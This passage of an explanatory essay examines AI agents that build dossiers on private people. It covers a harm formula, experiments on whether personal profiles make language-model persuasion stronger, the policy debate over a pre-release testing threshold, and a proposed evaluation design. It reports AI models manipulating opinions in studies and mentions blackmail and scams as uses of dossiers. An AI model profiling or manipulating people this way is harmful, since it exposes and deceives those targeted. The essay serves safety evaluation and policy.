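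A system can also score higher because of the people it is tested on. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) tested several AI systems on 30 consenting scholars, each the first author of a paper at a computer science conference. The researchers chose scholars because they have plenty of reliable public data, and describe this as a worst case. This choice is sensible for finding the upper limit of a system's ability, but the system may do much worse on people with less public data, such as bus drivers. Correctly naming a professor's university also adds little to what the university's website already provides.

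A low score can be just as misleading, because a result that most companies would call a failure might be good enough for a secret police force. Lermen and colleagues found 8.5% of the matches at 90% precision in their hardest test, which used only opinions about films. Under the same conditions, a search for 100,000 dissidents would expose 8,500 of them and wrongly name about 940 others.

The harm from a profiling system depends on several quantities:

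$$H = N\,(p\,h_{\text{true}} + w\,h_{\text{false}})$$

Here $N$ is the number of people profiled. For each person, $p$ is the average number of damaging true facts the system finds, and $w$ is the average number of damaging false claims it makes. The two values of $h$ are the average harm from each such fact and from each such claim. A typical benchmark estimates only something close to $p$.

False claims can contribute a lot to the harm. At the error rates in the volunteers' dossiers, 100,000 dossiers of 200 claims each would contain about 78,000 false statements that could be very harmful. Some would do no damage because nobody would believe or act on them.

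### Does a profile make people easier to manipulate?

Companies and regulators already treat manipulation as a possible danger, so profiling would be easier to classify if it clearly made manipulation more effective. Several experiments have tested this by giving a language model information about the person it is meant to persuade.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people take part in short online debates about US political and social issues. Each person argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

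With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with its side by 81.2% compared with human opponents who had none. That is equivalent to GPT-4 being more persuasive in 64.4% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive (1.812/2.812). Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, too little to distinguish from chance. Human opponents who received the information did no better than those who didn't.

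The experiment shows that GPT-4 with personal information out-argued people, but not that the information was the reason. Testing that requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it, and there were only 150 debates of each kind. The original paper concluded that the information made the difference, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error in this comparison. The corrected estimate is that the information raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07).

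A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation had a small effect. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Others were also trained on such opinions together with nine demographic and political facts about each person. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60.

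The two results are compatible because the debate study's interval is wide enough to include a very small benefit. The larger study gives the better estimate of the effect's size, at least for political conversations of about nine minutes.

Other researchers think such studies tailor messages to the wrong attributes. Teeny and Matz argue that people may not care much about their own demographics, and that tailoring to personality or moral values would work better. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological traits influenced them more in consumer marketing, political appeals and health messages. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their earlier result, in which they found no benefit from demographic tailoring, may be a lower limit on what AI can do.

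The most recent trial found the opposite effect. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city that was planning flood barriers, and gave them experts' advice to set aside money for the project's risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. For some participants, it explained its points through their job, studies or hobbies. The assistant was most persuasive when it was neutral and didn't tailor its points. Adding either tailoring or a warm tone made it less persuasive, but adding both made little difference.

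The tailored assistant told people it was basing its explanation on their background, which may have put them off and which a manipulator would hide. In every condition, most people who had first accepted the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, so the assistant was effective even without a profile.

| Trial | Information about the person | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Odds 48.7% higher, not significant |
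| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes nine other facts | 0.43 points more |
| *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* | Personality and other psychological traits | More persuasive |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job or studies, and hobbies | Less persuasive unless the tone was warm |

In all four, participants supplied the information themselves, through surveys and questionnaires. A profiling system would have to infer it, and would sometimes be wrong. These errors would reduce the benefit of matched messages most for personality traits, which may be the most useful attributes for persuasion but are among the hardest to infer. Language models infer them poorly from posts. If the benefit of a matched message grows in proportion to the trait, a system whose estimates correlate at 0.3 with people's real scores would keep only about 30% of that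 benefit.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also calls the findings on personalisation conflicting and notes that earlier studies mostly measured what people believed rather than what they did.

Inference can also reveal things that nobody would write in a survey. Someone who learns of a hidden affair can blackmail the person having it without being persuasive, and a scammer who knows a missing relative's name can pretend to have news of them. These experiments tested arguments about policy, so they provide no evidence about threats or impersonation, where a dossier would probably be most useful.

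### The dispute over a threshold

According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to test models for intrusive investigation of ordinary people before release, as they do for cyberattacks. Their main argument is about scale, since in the past "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation".

Opponents of a threshold can reply that many small harms don't make a catastrophe. Delaying a model that crosses a capability threshold is justified because a single misuse could kill thousands of people, whereas a dossier harms one person and perhaps their family. Adding profiling to the list of thresholds could also distract safety teams from worse dangers. Supporters can answer that counting deaths and dollars misses political harm. If a government frightens 100,000 critics into silence, it also harms everyone who would have heard them.

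A second objection is that the agent only reads facts that are already public. American courts have partly rejected this reasoning for surveillance. Paleka and colleagues explain that, under the mosaic theory, following someone's movements for a long time can count as a search even if passers-by could see each movement. Similarly, public dates revealed the volunteer's affair, which was not itself public. Opponents can accept all of this and reply that the mosaic theory restricts what the police may do, not who may build a tool, so it supports rules on use.

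Supporters can add that exposure is hard to reverse. A bank can replace a stolen card number, but changing a name or moving house is much harder, and old web pages remain. This is a good reason to prevent such harm before release instead of punishing it afterwards. Opponents can answer that a single exposed fact, such as a home address, can do lasting damage, so a threshold for mass profiling would miss many irreversible harms.

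The strongest argument for treating profiling as dangerous is probably that states use it, since states can imprison people. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, almost entirely in secret. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, writes that US federal agencies can legally buy data that connects anonymous accounts to real names. Much of the article is a hypothetical scenario, but he presents this as already possible.

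A company's threshold might do little to prevent profiling by a state, which can use an open model, hire a contractor or build its own system. In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, Epstein (2026) wants to stop the federal government from combining Americans' personal data and proposes a privacy law that would limit the data available to it. The Massachusetts Senate had passed such a bill by February 2026.

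This supports the view that laws on use fit profiling better than limits on models. But states write the laws and often exempt themselves. Privacy International cites the United Kingdom, where intelligence agencies are exempt from many of the rules. Bondank (2026) makes a similar complaint about the United States in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*. The company Flock promised to read number plates, but its system can now track dissenters, and the law has not caught up. Defenders of laws on use can fairly answer that a weak law is a reason to pass a better one, and that a company's voluntary threshold is easier to abandon than a statute.

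The last objection is that harmless work also requires connecting scattered facts about people. Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes how journalists used several AI agents, under human supervision, to sift ten thousand Russian social media posts while investigating a nationalist vigilante movement. A model that couldn't connect such facts would be useless for that investigation, for tracing a family tree, or for checking a new business partner.

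A threshold can limit who uses a skill without removing it from the model. When a model crosses a company's threshold for cyberattacks, the company restricts who can use its most dangerous functions and monitors their use more closely, but programmers can still use the model to write code. A company could similarly let anyone research a public figure, but require a stated purpose and a verified identity before the agent investigates hundreds of private people. Opponents of a threshold would still have a point about borderline cases, since a newspaper with a leaked list of bribe-takers also needs to investigate hundreds of people who don't want it to.

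These arguments support testing for profiling more strongly than they support setting a threshold for it alongside those for biological weapons. A company can test for profiling without first deciding that it is catastrophic, and the results would show whether the benefits of stricter rules outweigh the burden on journalists and other honest users.

### What an adequate evaluation would measure

A proper test would start with the three groups that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend: investigators using ordinary search tools and paid databases but no generative AI, the agent alone, and other investigators working with the agent. The test should add a fourth group of untrained people, because stalkers and most scammers aren't professionals.

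The people investigated should resemble the population, including those who post little or use pseudonyms carefully. They would have to consent and confirm the answers privately. With 200 volunteers, one set of investigations at $284 per person and one run of the agent at $70 per person would cost about $71,000. The other two groups and payments to volunteers would add to this, but the total would still be small for a leading AI company.

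Wrong answers should be scored separately from missing ones. A useful measure of cost would be the price per person profiled at a fixed precision, such as 95%, including the labor of checking claims. Volunteers should also rate how much damage each claim, true or false, could do.

Because researchers can't let people defraud or threaten volunteers to measure the harm, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest safe substitute tasks, which researchers first check by seeing whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. To test manipulation, for example, researchers could randomly give a chatbot no profile, a profile the participant supplied, one a system inferred, or somebody else's. Comparing the inferred profile with the other three would show how much inference adds and how much its errors reduce the effect. The measured outcome should be an action, such as participants giving away part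 of their payment for the study.

Such a trial needs enough people to rule out effects that matter. If opinion shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a two-point difference with 95% power requires about 2,600 people per group, and detecting a 0.43-point difference requires about 56,000. A company therefore has to decide beforehand which effect is large enough to worry about, and should conclude that a model is safe only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. The corrected comparison in the GPT-4 debates would fail this requirement, because its interval runs from a slight disadvantage to more than double the odds.

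The evaluation should also test the safeguards by measuring how many people a determined user can investigate before the company notices, and how much it costs to start again with a new account. Large trials take months, and companies release models faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and repeating the human trial when the prediction exceeds a limit set in advance.
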